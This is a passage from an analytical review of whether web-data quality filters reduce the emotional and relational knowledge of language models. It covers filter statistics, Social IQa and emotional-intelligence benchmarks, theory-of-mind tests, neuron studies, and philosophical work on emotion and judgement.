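A document's format is only a rough guide to its emotional content, since a personal blog may be about spreadsheets and a court judgement may describe a marriage in painful detail. Counting documents by format also gives only a rough idea of what a filter does, because a filter can change which blogs a corpus contains without changing how many.

Wettig and colleagues measured how much of each filter's benefit comes from its mix of topics and formats. They trained models on data that matched the filter's topic and format shares but used pages picked at random within each category. Matching the shares reproduced 84% of the benefit of FineWeb-Edu's filter on a set of nine tests, but only 35% for DCLM's. Most of the DCLM filter's benefit must therefore come from which pages it chooses within categories. The personal blogs that make up 26.0% of its selection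 are not a representative sample, and they probably lean towards posts that explain something in an orderly way. A model trained on them might learn a good deal about how people advise one another and less about how they sound when they are upset.

The DCLM filter is also somewhat circular, since it selects human writing that resembles an earlier chatbot's output. If that chatbot comforted everyone in the same even tone, the filter would favour human writing in that tone.

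None of these studies directly measures how filtering changes the feelings expressed in a corpus. The closest evidence comes from Penedo and colleagues, who counted associated words to look for social bias. In FineWeb, words that tend to occur on the same pages as "woman" include "love", "dating", "life" and "family". In FineWeb-Edu, they include "pregnancy", "cancer", "mother", "children" and "family". The filter evidently moves the text from romance towards medicine. Not all of this is a loss, because much of the removed text about intimacy may have been advertising for dating sites, which contains little knowledge about love. The same analysis linked the names of religions in FineWeb to phrases such as "christian dating" and "jewish singles".

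Both teams have published their data, so a better measurement is possible. Human readers could rate a few thousand pages from each side of a filter's threshold, noting whether the writer expresses a feeling, whose feeling it is and whether anyone responds to it. Whether anyone responds matters for the worry about judgement, because a model can learn to console people only from text in which someone tries to console another person.

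### Whose writing disappears

Filters also differ in whose writing they remove. *AboutMe* (Li Lucy and colleagues, 2024) uses website owners' descriptions of themselves to measure how quality filters amplify or suppress writing by topic, region and occupation. By the formula above, about 3% of the tokens in WebOrganizer's category for such pages survive the FineWeb-Edu filter and 5% survive DCLM. The filtered training data therefore contains few of the pages on which ordinary people introduce themselves.

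Penedo and colleagues offer indirect evidence on the same question. They trained otherwise identical models on FineWeb and on FineWeb-Edu, then measured how well each predicted text from various sources. They report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average penalty per token, so a lower figure means better prediction. The FineWeb-Edu model predicted research papers better than the FineWeb model did (23.4 against 32.3) but predicted Reddit posts worse (29.9 against 23.8).

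The biggest difference was on tweets. On a set in African American English, perplexity rose 133%, from 246.9 for the FineWeb model to 575.1 for the FineWeb-Edu model, whose training data was filtered for educational value. On a matching set in white American English, it rose 95%, from 98.5 to 192.4. High perplexity is expected on tweets because they are short and full of slang and names. But people express affection and irritation in this sort of language, and a model that predicts it badly has presumably learned less about how they do so.

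### Choosing a mixture to suit a test

Filters score one page at a time, but developers can also decide directly how much of each topic to include. Wettig and colleagues show how much that decision depends on the test used to make it. They trained 512 very small models, each on a different random mixture of topics, and measured how well each one predicted the right answers to a set of questions. They then fitted a statistical model to these results to predict how any mixture would perform, and used it to search for the best one. They capped each topic at 6.5 times its original share to avoid running out of pages.

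They did this first for MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions on academic and professional subjects. The best predicted mixture raised Science & Technology from 4.1% to 26.3% and cut Social Life from 4.8% to 0.1%. For HellaSwag, in which the model chooses the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, Social Life rose to 6.1% and Home & Hobbies nearly tripled to 16.5%. A mixture chosen to suit both tests put Social Life at 5.1%.

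A developer who judged data by exam questions alone would therefore have removed nearly all the pages about families and friends, without deciding that such pages were bad. Adding a single test about everyday life brought them back. Wettig and colleagues conclude that data quality depends on the tasks used to measure it.

The best mixture of formats for MMLU kept the five personal formats at 36.1%, the same share as in the original corpus, and slightly raised the share of personal blogs. Text about science seems to help with exam questions even when the writing is chatty. The researchers warn that predictions from such small models are noisy and may not carry over to large ones, so the exact figures deserve little trust, but the difference between 0.1% and 6.1% is large enough that its direction is probably right.

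### Effects on answers to social questions

This matters mainly if models learn less about people from the text that remains. To test the effect of each selection, Wettig and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion weights, each on about 29 billion tokens. One of their nine tests was Social IQa, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, such as why someone did something or how another person will feel about it. Guessing gives about 33% on Social IQa, which has three possible answers per question, and 25% on MMLU, which has four.

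| Training text | Social Life, % of tokens | MMLU, % correct | Social IQa, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quality filter | 4.8 | 30.3 | 49.9 |
| FineWeb-Edu filter | 1.3 | 34.3 | 47.9 |
| DCLM filter | 4.4 | 33.4 | 50.7 |
| Topics chosen for MMLU | 0.1 | 32.3 | 48.8 |
| Topics chosen for HellaSwag | 6.1 | 30.1 | 47.6 |
| Topics chosen for both | 5.1 | 31.4 | 47.8 |

The first three rows are consistent with the worry. The filter that removes most of Social Life raises exam scores by 4 points but lowers scores on social questions by 2, whereas the filter that keeps it improves both. The last three rows do not fit this pattern, because the mixture with the most pages about relationships has the lowest Social IQa score in the table, more than a point below the mixture with almost none.

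Noise is the most likely explanation. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points from the choice of questions alone. Training the same model again with its data in a different order would add more variation. Wettig and colleagues report Social IQa scores for 17 models, all between 47.4 and 50.7. A 2-point difference within such a narrow range is weak evidence of a real effect. The gain on MMLU is more likely to be real, because that test has many more questions and Penedo and colleagues found a similar gain, from 33% to 37%, with models trained on twelve times as much text.

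Pages about relationships may make little difference to scores on Social IQa, because its questions cover ordinary motives and reactions, which people mention in all kinds of writing. A recipe blog may describe a child refusing dinner and the parent's reply, and a match report may describe a player apologising to his captain. Models this small have also learned little overall, so their scores may be a poor guide to how filtering the training data affects a large model.

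Wettig and colleagues also found that developers can combine a quality filter with a balanced corpus. They fixed the share of each topic and format in advance, using the mixture for both tests, and applied the FineWeb-Edu filter separately within each category. The model's average over the nine tests rose from 54.2% to 56.2%, and its Social IQa score rose from 47.9% to 49.4%. The Social IQa rise is again within the noise, but the MMLU score was almost unchanged (34.2% against 34.3%).

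### A larger model with a science-heavy mix

Olmo 3 provides a test at a more realistic scale. Its largest version has 32 billion weights and was trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens, nearly 200 times as many as the models above. The mix is 76.1% web pages, 13.6% academic PDFs and 6.9% code, although code was only about 1.5% of the text the team had collected.

*Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) explains how the team chose the proportions. Like Wettig and colleagues, the team trained many small models on different mixtures, but it aimed for the best average score on 52 tests of mathematics, code and commonsense. A single test of social understanding would count for about 2% of such an average. According to Ettinger and colleagues, the resulting mixture "dramatically upweights" science and software among the web pages. In a trial with models of 1 billion weights, scores fell slightly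 on 13 of 54 tests and improved or stayed level on the rest.

The Olmo team also used a quality filter like DCLM's, but with more chatbot conversations among its examples of good text. They applied it within each topic, so a page about friendship was ranked only against other pages in Social Life. In one of their examples, they discard the lowest-scoring 40% of a topic and repeat the top 5% seven times. Filtering within topics protects each topic's share of the data, but the repeated pages are the ones that read most like a chatbot's answers.

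A later stage of training used 100 billion tokens of more specialised text, much of it written by other models. About 40% was some form of mathematics or code. Another 5.9% came from Reddit, but the team kept only forums with academic content and used GPT-4o mini to turn each post and its reply into multiple-choice questions. This conversion can preserve the facts in a discussion but loses most of how one person answered another.

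If training data this heavy in science damaged social understanding, Olmo 3 should score lower on Social IQa. The table compares Olmo 3 with the other large models that Ettinger and colleagues tested, all before they were trained as assistants. The science column gives results on the MMLU questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

| Model | Training data published | Social IQa | MMLU science |
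|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | no | 86.6 | 79.7 |
| Seed 36B | no | 84.9 | 82.8 |
| Olmo 3 32B | yes | 83.9 | 70.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | no | 83.5 | 70.0 |
| K2 V2 70B | yes | 83.0 | 66.5 |
| Marin 32B | yes | 82.4 | 68.4 |
| OLMo 2 32B | yes | 82.3 | 64.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | no | 81.2 | 74.9 |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | no | 81.0 | 76.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | no | 81.0 | 65.8 |
| Apertus 70B | yes | 79.3 | 57.8 |
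| Gaperon 24B | yes | 71.3 | 45.3 |

Olmo 3 ranks third of the twelve models, and first among those whose developers publish their data. The table shows no sign of a trade-off between performance on science and on social questions. The two models with the highest science scores also do best on social questions, and the two with the lowest do worst. Among the other models the relation is loose, as Mistral and Gemma 3 show. The table cannot isolate the effect of the data mix, since the models also differ in size, design and amount of training.

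OLMo 2, the same team's previous model, is a slightly closer comparison. From OLMo 2 to the newer model, the average score on code nearly doubled, from 20.5 to 39.7, and the score on Social IQa rose from 82.3 to 83.9. General knowledge scores fell, from 79.1 to 75.3 on quiz questions from the television programme *Jeopardy!* and from 87.5 to 84.8 on HellaSwag. The smaller versions, with 7 billion weights, changed in the same way, with Social IQa up from 77.5 to 80.3 and *Jeopardy!* down from 70.8 to 60.4. The emphasis on science and code may have reduced the models' knowledge of trivia, but Social IQa shows no loss of social understanding.

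Quantity probably helps explain this. If Social Life made up only 1% of Olmo 3's web pages, it would still come to about 45 billion tokens, more than the whole training set of the models that Wettig and colleagues compared. So a corpus of this size can still contain plenty to learn from after heavy filtering.

Olmo 3's score of 83.9% on Social IQa may also partly reflect practice with multiple-choice questions. Its later training included billions of tokens of them, and the team found that those made from Reddit posts raised scores on a group of tests that includes Social IQa by over 2 points. Social IQa also covers only what fits into a short question with one agreed answer, so a model could score 83.9% and still lack whatever the discarded diaries might have taught it about how long grief lasts or how differently people want to be treated.

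Nobody outside the companies can run the same checks on the best-known models. Penedo and colleagues note that developers often treat data selection as a trade secret, even when they release the finished model, as Meta did with Llama 3. They report that Meta and Microsoft used educational-content filters to build Llama 3 and Phi-3, but the resulting corpora are not public. OpenAI and Anthropic use their own web crawlers and do not publish the data mixes behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their filters may resemble FineWeb-Edu's, DCLM's or neither. Those two published filters differ so much that it is hard to infer how much personal writing a model was trained on just from knowing that its developer filters for quality.

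## What models know about feelings and relationships

The data behind the best-known models is secret, but anyone can test the models. People may mean three things when they say a model understands feelings. One is knowledge about emotions, such as the fact that fear can show as irritation. Another is skill in a live exchange, which includes noticing that a patient who says he is fine is not, and finding a reply that helps him. The third is knowing what a feeling is like, which comes only from having felt it. A person can have one of these without another. A psychology student may know a great deal about fear but be bad at comforting patients, and a nurse may comfort a widow without ever having lost anyone.

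### Standard tests of emotional intelligence

Psychologists often test emotional intelligence with multiple-choice questions about short scenes. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker decides whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five published tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times. The models averaged 81%, against 56% for people in the original validation studies.

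| Test | What the test-taker chooses | Questions | Models, % | People, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion management (STEM) | the most effective action for someone who is upset | 44 | 78 | 52 |
| Emotion understanding (STEU) | what someone most likely feels, or what caused it | 42 | 78 | 60 |
| Blended emotions (GEMOK) | the two emotions that someone felt | 20 | 85 | 67 |
| Regulating one's own emotions (GECo) | two thoughts about a setback at work | 28 | 86 | 56 |
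| Managing others' emotions (GECo) | how to treat an upset colleague or client | 20 | 75 | 45 |

The human participants were mostly university students and online workers, so the results do not show that models know more than nurses or therapists. The comparison also seems to favour the models on the test of regulating one's own emotions. In one question, you finish a big project and your boss complains that you neglected your other projects. The options include thinking of the client's praise and thinking that the boss is always unfair to you. People are asked to pick the two thoughts they would have, and they lose marks if they honestly pick the one about the unfair boss. A model has no boss, so its answer more likely reflects descriptions of healthy thinking in its training data.

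Each question offers two healthy thoughts and two unhealthy ones. Test-takers pick two and get half a mark for each healthy one, so random guessing would average 50%. People scored only 56%, which probably reflects how they react to bad news at work more than whether they can recognise good advice.

A broader objection is that these tests reward textbook answers. Experts chose the correct answers for the emotion management test, and those for the other four tests come largely from psychological theories. The test of managing others' emotions, for example, uses a theory that distinguishes five ways of handling conflict, such as compromise and avoidance, and each is the correct answer to four of the 20 questions. A model trained on text about the theory has an advantage. This knowledge is still about emotions, but it is explicit, and even a filter that favours textbooks would have kept it in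 the corpus.

The models may also have seen some of the questions, since the full question lists for three of the tests are online. But they scored highest on the regulation test, whose questions are under copyright, so memorisation is unlikely to fully explain their scores. Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests, including the answer keys. People judged 88% of its 105 new scenes not to be very similar to any of the originals. When 467 people each took an original test and its new counterpart, they averaged 62% on the originals and 63% on the new versions.

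That average combines very different results. On the emotion management test, people agreed with ChatGPT-4's answer key 93% of the time, compared with 69% for the original test. On blended emotions, they agreed with it only 47% of the time, compared with 68%. The model's answers seem to match most people's idea of what a sensible person does when upset, though its questions may have been too easy. It did worse at describing two emotions at once so that readers could recognise both.

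EmoBench, a 2024 test, is meant to measure whether models can reason about emotions and not just recognize them. Its questions cover mixed feelings and other people's perspectives, and some ask the model to choose what to do. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) describes EmoBench as an improvement on simpler tests, but notes that every question is still a single piece of text with a list of options. The scoring also doesn't directly account for whether the chosen action would help or harm anyone.

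### Hidden feelings and live conversation

*Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents FACET, a newer test that measures knowledge and conversation separately. The researchers wrote 480 items in English and Chinese, with help from experts, and gave them to nine models from 2025. Some items have a correct answer, such as the emotion a character feels. Others call for a reply to someone who is upset. The researchers compared the models' replies in pairs and converted the wins and losses into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The table gives the results for the English items.

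| Model | Apparent emotions, % | Hidden emotions, % | All items with a correct answer, % | Conversation rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.7 | 38.3 | 57.4 | 1041 |
| GPT-5 | 60.3 | 31.9 | 53.8 | 949 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.2 | 33.3 | 53.4 | 1079 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 46.9 | 30.8 | 49.7 | 1080 |
| Grok 4 | 52.8 | 30.6 | 47.1 | 1089 |
| Kimi K2 | 47.5 | 23.3 | 46.9 | 1263 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 46.9 | 25.8 | 44.0 | 1164 |
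| GLM-4.5 | 47.5 | 24.7 | 43.7 | 1150 |
| Qwen3 235B | 43.3 | 24.2 | 39.8 | 891 |

Qwen3 came last on both measures. Among the other eight models, the ranking for conversation was almost the reverse of the ranking for correct answers. GPT-5 came second on the questions but second from last in conversation, and it won only 1.4% of its English comparisons with Kimi K2, excluding draws. Nine models are too few to show that knowledge and conversational skill generally diverge, but a high score on the questions did not guarantee a good reply. *AttuneBench* (2026), which tested eleven models in emotional conversations, similarly found that models good at tracking a person's feelings were not reliably good at inferring behaviour, predicting the person's preferences, or replying.

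Every model did worse on hidden emotions than on apparent ones. In one scene, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature without saying how to improve it, and the junior asks, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models labeled the junior as aggrieved, but the answer key lists dissatisfaction or aversion. Lv and colleagues suggest that the training data is the cause. People who feel wronged often say so in writing, but they tend to express resistance through rank and politeness, which are hard to see in a dialogue removed from its setting. If so, reporting bias affects what models learn about feelings.

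The researchers did not test this explanation against any corpus, and the label is debatable, since the junior could easily be both hurt and annoyed. GPT-5 also did much better in Chinese, where it identified 57.6% of the hidden emotions, than in English, where it identified 31.9%. A lack of knowledge alone doesn't explain this gap. The model may have failed to apply what it knew in English, or the cues may have been less clear in the English version.

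The conversations show why GPT-5 rated poorly. In one, a woman has prepared a candlelit anniversary dinner, and her husband comes home late without a gift, although he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. Doubao recognized that she was hurt because he had remembered that birthday but forgotten their anniversary. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then gave her a structured list of ways to communicate and possible solutions. Its English ratings were the lowest of the nine for natural expression and for matching the user's emotion, but the second highest for helping the user regulate emotion. Its low overall rating may therefore partly reflect a dislike of advice presented as a list of options.

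A lack of relevant training text probably doesn't explain GPT-5's difficulty. It recognised feelings better than Kimi K2 did, and all these models were presumably trained on many examples of people comforting one another. Lv and colleagues think that training on human preferences has pushed some models towards safe, formulaic replies. Models that relied on stock phrases such as "I understand how you feel" received lower ratings. These phrases could also arise because common replies overshadow rarer ones in pretraining.

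Safety training probably affects judgements of risk as well. Several models overestimated the danger to a user who complained of stress at work but was looking forward to a holiday. A developer may well prefer this mistake to missing a suicidal user. This is another sign that a model's answer about a feeling depends on what its developers rewarded as well as on the text it was trained on.

Conversation ratings measure how well a model responds to a stranger, so even a high rating leaves out most relational knowledge. Doubao's reply to the wife sounds perceptive, but it takes her side after hearing about one evening. A friend of the couple might know, as none of the models could, that the husband had spent the day at the hospital with his father, or that he forgets every year and she has had enough.

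### New versions of an old story

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want and feel. The classic test is the Sally-Anne story, which psychologists use with young children. In the version in *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (Getachew and Saparov, 2025), Sally puts a toy on top of a bed and leaves the room, and Anne hides it under the bed. The question is where Sally will look first when she comes back. The correct answer is on top of the bed, because Sally did not see Anne move the toy. Children younger than about four and a half tend to say under the bed.

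In the usual story, Anne moves Sally's toy from on top of the bed to under it while Sally is away, so Sally should look on top of the bed when she returns. If Anne sends Sally a message before she returns saying where the toy is, Sally should look under the bed instead, but a model that has only memorised the usual answer will still say on top of it. Getachew and Saparov cite a 2023 paper by the psychologist Tomer Ullman, who found that trivial changes to such stories lowered models' scores. The original story is so well known that it probably appears many times in any large corpus, so a model that passes the original version has proved little.

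To avoid this problem, Getachew and Saparov wrote a program called StorySim that generates new stories. Characters walk between rooms and can see only who is in the same room. Bob sees Alice go to one room, and she later moves to another out of his sight. The program fills in the other events at random, and the model has to say where Bob thinks Alice is. GPT-4 and DeepSeek R1 both got the original Sally-Anne story right every time. On new stories of the same length (five events), GPT-4 scored 75% and R1 scored 87%.

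Those scores are far higher than a model could get by memorising one story, so the models had learned something more general, but it was less reliable than their perfect scores suggested. Twelve students who each answered 50 StorySim questions averaged 96% correct. Getachew and Saparov asked models where one character thinks a second character thinks a third is, in stories of 100 events. GPT-5.4, which they tested in March 2026, did only 9 percentage points better than GPT-4.

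Getachew and Saparov also asked the models about the same events without mentioning beliefs. Instead of "Where does Bob think Charlie thinks Alice is?", they asked where Alice went when Bob and Charlie were in the room with her. All the models did better on this version. They conclude that reasoning about minds is harder for the models than keeping track of the world. But the version without beliefs also specifies which event to look for. To answer the belief question, a model has to find that event among a hundred, so some of the difference may come from the search.

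The mistakes look more like failures to keep track of details than failures of empathy. GPT-4 most often replied that it did not have enough information. R1 tried to reconstruct the whole story and reached its length limit before answering. Another common mistake was naming the room where the two characters had first met. A nurse might also lose track of who had seen whom over a hundred room changes, but still know at once that a patient has not yet heard his diagnosis. The tests do show a weakness that could matter in ordinary advice, for instance when a user describes a family quarrel in which each relative has heard a different version of events.

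### Reading between the lines of a dialogue

Listeners in a conversation often have to work out a meaning that nobody states. *SocialNLI* (Deo, Sanders and Van Durme, 2025) tested this with 243 passages of dialogue that contain sarcasm or irony. The passages come from the television comedy *Friends*, so they are scripted and probably neater than real talk. Models wrote statements about what the characters meant or felt, some deliberately worse than others, and crowdworkers rated 1,400 of these statements on a scale from 0% to 100% true.

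The researchers had each model argue both for and against a statement. The model then gave a score to each argument, *s*⁺ for the supporting one and *s*⁻ for the opposing one. They combined the scores into a probability that the statement is true:

*P* = *s*⁺(1 − *s*⁻) / [*s*⁺(1 − *s*⁻) + (1 − *s*⁺)*s*⁻]

For example, if a model gives the supporting argument 0.8 and the opposing one 0.4, the result is 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.08), or about 0.86. A model that understood the dialogue as people do should give high probabilities to the statements that people rated highly, but the six models hardly did. The correlation with human ratings was highest for GPT-4o, at 0.15, and slightly negative for DeepSeek V3, at −0.14.

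These correlations probably make the models look worse than they are. People rated most statements as likely to be true, with an average of 86%, so the models had to reproduce fairly small differences between plausible statements. Deo and colleagues acknowledge that they collected few ratings per statement to save money, which makes those differences noisy. The method also requires the models to put numbers on arguments, which is a separate skill from understanding a joke.

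When people checked the arguments themselves, the models did much better. The checkers judged 92.6% of human explanations accurate, against 85.2% for OpenAI's o1 and 80.4% for GPT-4o. This part of the study used only 27 statements from nine dialogues, so the gap between people and o1 is equivalent to two statements. The models could usually explain what a sarcastic remark might mean, but they were worse at judging how likely that meaning was, as the small models in the colour experiments were at judging which colour was typical.

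All of these models are from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may do better. Even a perfect score would not show how well a model handles unscripted conversation. A sarcastic line in a comedy usually gets a reaction that helps to reveal the sarcasm, but someone at home may say "lovely" about a burnt dinner and get no reply.

### People and pianos

An earlier test suggests that text-trained models do better on questions about people than on questions about objects, the opposite of what we would expect if they had a special gap in social knowledge. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 openly available models, with 1.3 to 70 billion weights, on 4,374 items in eleven areas of basic knowledge.

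Each item consists of two situations and two conclusions. In one item, a piano is in front of Ali, who turns either left or right, and the piano ends up on his right or his left. In another, one person is either polite or rude to another, and so either respects or insults them. The researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each conclusion after each situation. A model gets full marks only if each conclusion is more probable after the situation it matches, and half marks if this holds for just one. It cannot succeed by assigning a higher probability to whichever conclusion sounds more natural in general. Guessing would average 50%.

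On average, the models did best on social interactions, with a mean score of 86% and a highest score of 95%, compared with 100% for people. They did worst on spatial relations such as left and right, with a mean of 62% and a highest score of 75%, compared with 96% for people.

Ivanova and colleagues expected areas that depend on perception to be harder for models because of reporting bias, people's tendency to leave the obvious unwritten. For example, people rarely write that a piano in front of them will be on their right after they turn left, but how people treat one another is the subject of most novels and much gossip. On this evidence, reporting bias harms knowledge of physical space more than knowledge of common social situations.

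The social items may also be easier because of their wording. "Polite" and "respecting" tend to occur together, so a model can match them without using any information about behaviour. The researchers also tested a much simpler program that compares words only by the other words they usually appear with, and the models tended to do well on the items that this program got right. People's scores did not follow this pattern. The area of knowledge still made a difference after the researchers allowed for sentence length, word frequency and the design of the items, so wording does not explain the whole result.

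The items are also very basic. Knowing that rudeness is insulting is much easier than knowing how much teasing a particular friend will accept. EWoK is evidence against the idea that text contains little about people, but it cannot show that text contains enough for difficult cases. The models it tested are now old, and today's may have closed much of the gap on pianos.

### Inside the models

Test scores alone cannot show whether a model works out what people feel through a common mechanism, as Davies's conditions for tacit knowledge require, or through many separate tricks. Researchers can partly distinguish these possibilities by examining the model's neurons, the units in the network that each compute one number for every token.

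*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) examines six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, using 46 tasks that cover language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers. For example, Ali has just won a competition in one version and lost it in the other, and the model has to say how he feels.

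Their method estimates how much each neuron contributes to the answer. It multiplies two quantities:

contribution = (activity in the original − activity in the altered version) × sensitivity of the answer to that neuron

A neuron scores highly only if it both responds to the difference between winning and losing and affects whether the model says "joyful" or "sad". The researchers compared the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. Tasks from the same area shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, and tasks from different areas shared 3.0%.

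They then disrupted the top neurons for one task by setting their activity to what it would have been in the altered version, and tested the model on the other tasks. Disrupting the neurons for a social task lowered accuracy on other social tasks by 7.9% on average and on tasks from other areas by 2.0%. The models therefore seem to have components that help with emotions, beliefs and social norms in general.

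Social reasoning was the least unified of the four areas. Disrupting the neurons for one formal task lowered accuracy on other formal tasks by 32.0%, compared with 16.0% for physical reasoning. Perhaps inferring sadness from a lost competition has less in common with judging whether a remark is appropriate than addition has with subtraction. Shared vocabulary could make the social tasks look related, so Han and colleagues tested GPT-2, an old model that can represent the meanings of social words but could not solve the reasoning tasks. GPT-2 showed a division between language and everything else, but no separate social component.

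A related experiment found that the social components are also used for other tasks. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use the same components for theory of mind and for understanding implied meaning, such as irony or a hint. Across 48 models, scores on the two kinds of test correlated at 0.68. This could be because better models are better at everything, so the researchers also intervened in 20 of the models. They compared each model's activity on stories that involve beliefs or intentions with its activity on similar stories that do not, then switched off the units whose activity differed most, up to 1% of all units.

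Switching off these units lowered scores on tests of theory of mind and implied meaning more than switching off an equal number of unresponsive units did. The difference was small and came mainly from three of the eight ways of selecting units. The researchers could not show that the units mattered more for implied meaning than for basic language. They call their evidence suggestive, which seems right.

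The same units also mattered for entity tracking, such as keeping track of which object is in which box. This fits the mistakes in StorySim, where the models lost track of people and rooms. A theory-of-mind test may therefore partly measure a model's memory for who went where. If so, more text about feelings might do little for a model's score, while practice at following long stories might help.

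### Acquaintance with a feeling

These experiments test function, meaning how a component affects a model's answers. If disrupting certain neurons makes a model worse at predicting sadness, the model was using those neurons to process information about sadness. This does not show that the model feels sad, since the same neurons would help it describe a character in a novel, and a reader can follow a character's grief without grieving. It also does not show that the model feels nothing, because no one knows which functions, if any, are enough for experience.

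Schlegel and colleagues distinguish cognitive empathy, or reasoning accurately about someone's emotions, from affective empathy, or feeling with them, and claim only the first for the models. They also see some advantages in using a model, because people give worse support when they are tired, in a bad mood or distracted, while a model can offer the same quality every time. In the FACET conversations, however, repeated phrases made replies seem less sincere.

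Ratings of empathy do not measure acquaintance with feelings either. Schlegel and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT 3.5's answers to patients' medical questions from an online forum were rated more empathetic than physicians' answers. These ratings describe how the answers read. A busy physician may write two blunt lines and still be worried about the patient, and a program can produce a warm paragraph in seconds.

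Patients may care about this difference. When someone in a bereavement group says "I lost my husband too", the comfort depends on the sentence being true. From a chatbot, it would be false. Even an honest reply, such as one saying that the first winter is often the hardest, may mean less to a widow once she knows it didn't come from someone who has lived through one. Researchers can measure this by showing two groups the same replies and telling only one group that a machine wrote them. If that group values the replies less, neither better wording alone nor more training text about grief is likely to make up the difference.

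## Whether good judgement needs emotional and relational knowledge

A widow may take less comfort from someone who has never lost anyone, but that person could still give her sound advice. The last of the four claims behind the worry, that a lack of emotional and relational knowledge distorts judgement, implies that the advice would probably be worse too. It rests on an argument that goes roughly as follows:

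1. People notice some morally relevant facts through emotion or through knowing a particular person.
2. Descriptions do not fully convey this way of noticing.
3. A judge who has learned only from descriptions will therefore miss some of what matters.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow. Suppose the nurse who senses that her patient is frightened writes in his notes that he is afraid and likes to talk about his daughter. A surgeon who reads the notes learns both facts without noticing either himself. Words can therefore pass on a fact that somebody first noticed through feeling, even if they cannot pass on the ability to notice it. The argument is strongest where nobody has written such a note, as with a new patient, and weakest in familiar situations that people have often described.

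### Emotions as judgements of value

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum was lecturing in Dublin when she heard that her mother, who had seemed to be recovering from an operation, was in danger. She flew home the next day and learned on arrival that her mother had died twenty minutes earlier. *Emotions as Judgments of Value and Importance* (Nussbaum, 2004) uses these events to argue against the view that emotions are unthinking forces, like gusts of wind. Unlike a wind, her fear was about something, namely her mother. Her emotions also depended on her beliefs. On the plane she was angry with the flight attendants for smiling, but her anger faded when she reflected that they meant no offence. Her fear also involved seeing her mother as valuable, since she would not have feared in the same way for a branch on a tree near her house.

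Nussbaum goes further and identifies emotions with judgements. She borrows the Stoic idea that in a judgement, something first appears to be so and the person then accepts it. During the flight, the thought that she had lost her mother kept appearing, but she could neither accept nor reject it. In the hospital room she accepted it, and on her view the acceptance was the grief. Someone who told the nurses that a person she deeply loved was dead but that she was not at all disturbed would not have taken in what she was saying. If this is right, a person who feels nothing after such a loss has failed to recognise something about it.

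Philosophy Talk's *Emotions, Judgments, and Mattering* raises the objection that anger involves a feeling, and that the judgement that someone has wronged you might cause the anger without being the anger. Nussbaum argues that no particular bodily sensation is necessary for an emotion, because nobody would conclude that she was not grieving if her pulse had stayed below sixty. Her example is more convincing about pulse rates than about the felt pain of grief. But the first premise depends only on her weaker claim, that emotions contain beliefs about what matters.

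Nussbaum's theory gives less support to the second premise, and may even count against it. If grief is the acceptance of a proposition, someone can write that proposition down, as she does when she writes that a person she deeply loved, who was central to her life, had died. A stranger can understand and believe this, but he cannot accept it about his own life while his own mother is well. Nussbaum does add, in a note, that many adult emotions do not fit into sentences, and that music can express things that language cannot.

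Care ethicists make a similar claim about relationships. In the 1980s the psychologist Carol Gilligan argued that theories of moral development had undervalued moral thinking that starts from responsibilities to particular people. The philosopher Nel Noddings based ethics on the attention a carer gives someone and how that person responds. On this view, knowing the patient is part of judging well, so the nurse starts by finding out what he needs rather than by deciding what frightened patients in general are owed. A critic may reply that we will never know most of the people our decisions affect.

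### The gambling task

The neurologist Antonio Damasio had a more practical reason to think that judgement needs emotion. Some patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, managed their social lives badly although, according to *Decision Making Profile of Positive and Negative Anticipatory Skin Conductance Responders*, they scored adequately on standard tests of other mental abilities. Damasio proposed that they lacked "somatic markers", bodily reactions that people come to associate with particular options through past rewards and losses. These reactions steer other people towards or away from an option when its outcome is uncertain.

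Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues tested the idea with the Iowa Gambling Task. Players draw cards from four decks without knowing what each deck pays. The table combines the payoffs in *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* with the averages in *Is deck B a disadvantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*.

| Deck | Gain on every card | Losses in each ten cards | Result after ten cards |
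|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | one of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one of $250 | +$250 |

In the original studies, healthy players gradually moved to decks C and D, while the patients continued to prefer A and B. The experimenters also measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly. According to *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, the patients reacted when they won or lost, but their reactions before a choice did not come to differ between good and bad decks. They seem to have felt their losses without learning to feel wary of the bad decks.

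*Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* lists critics' main objections to the experiment: players may simply work out which decks pay, the emotion may follow the choice instead of guiding it, and healthy players differ greatly in strategy. Defenders answer that other kinds of data also support the hypothesis, and that Damasio never claimed that somatic markers were always unconscious or that they replaced reasoning.

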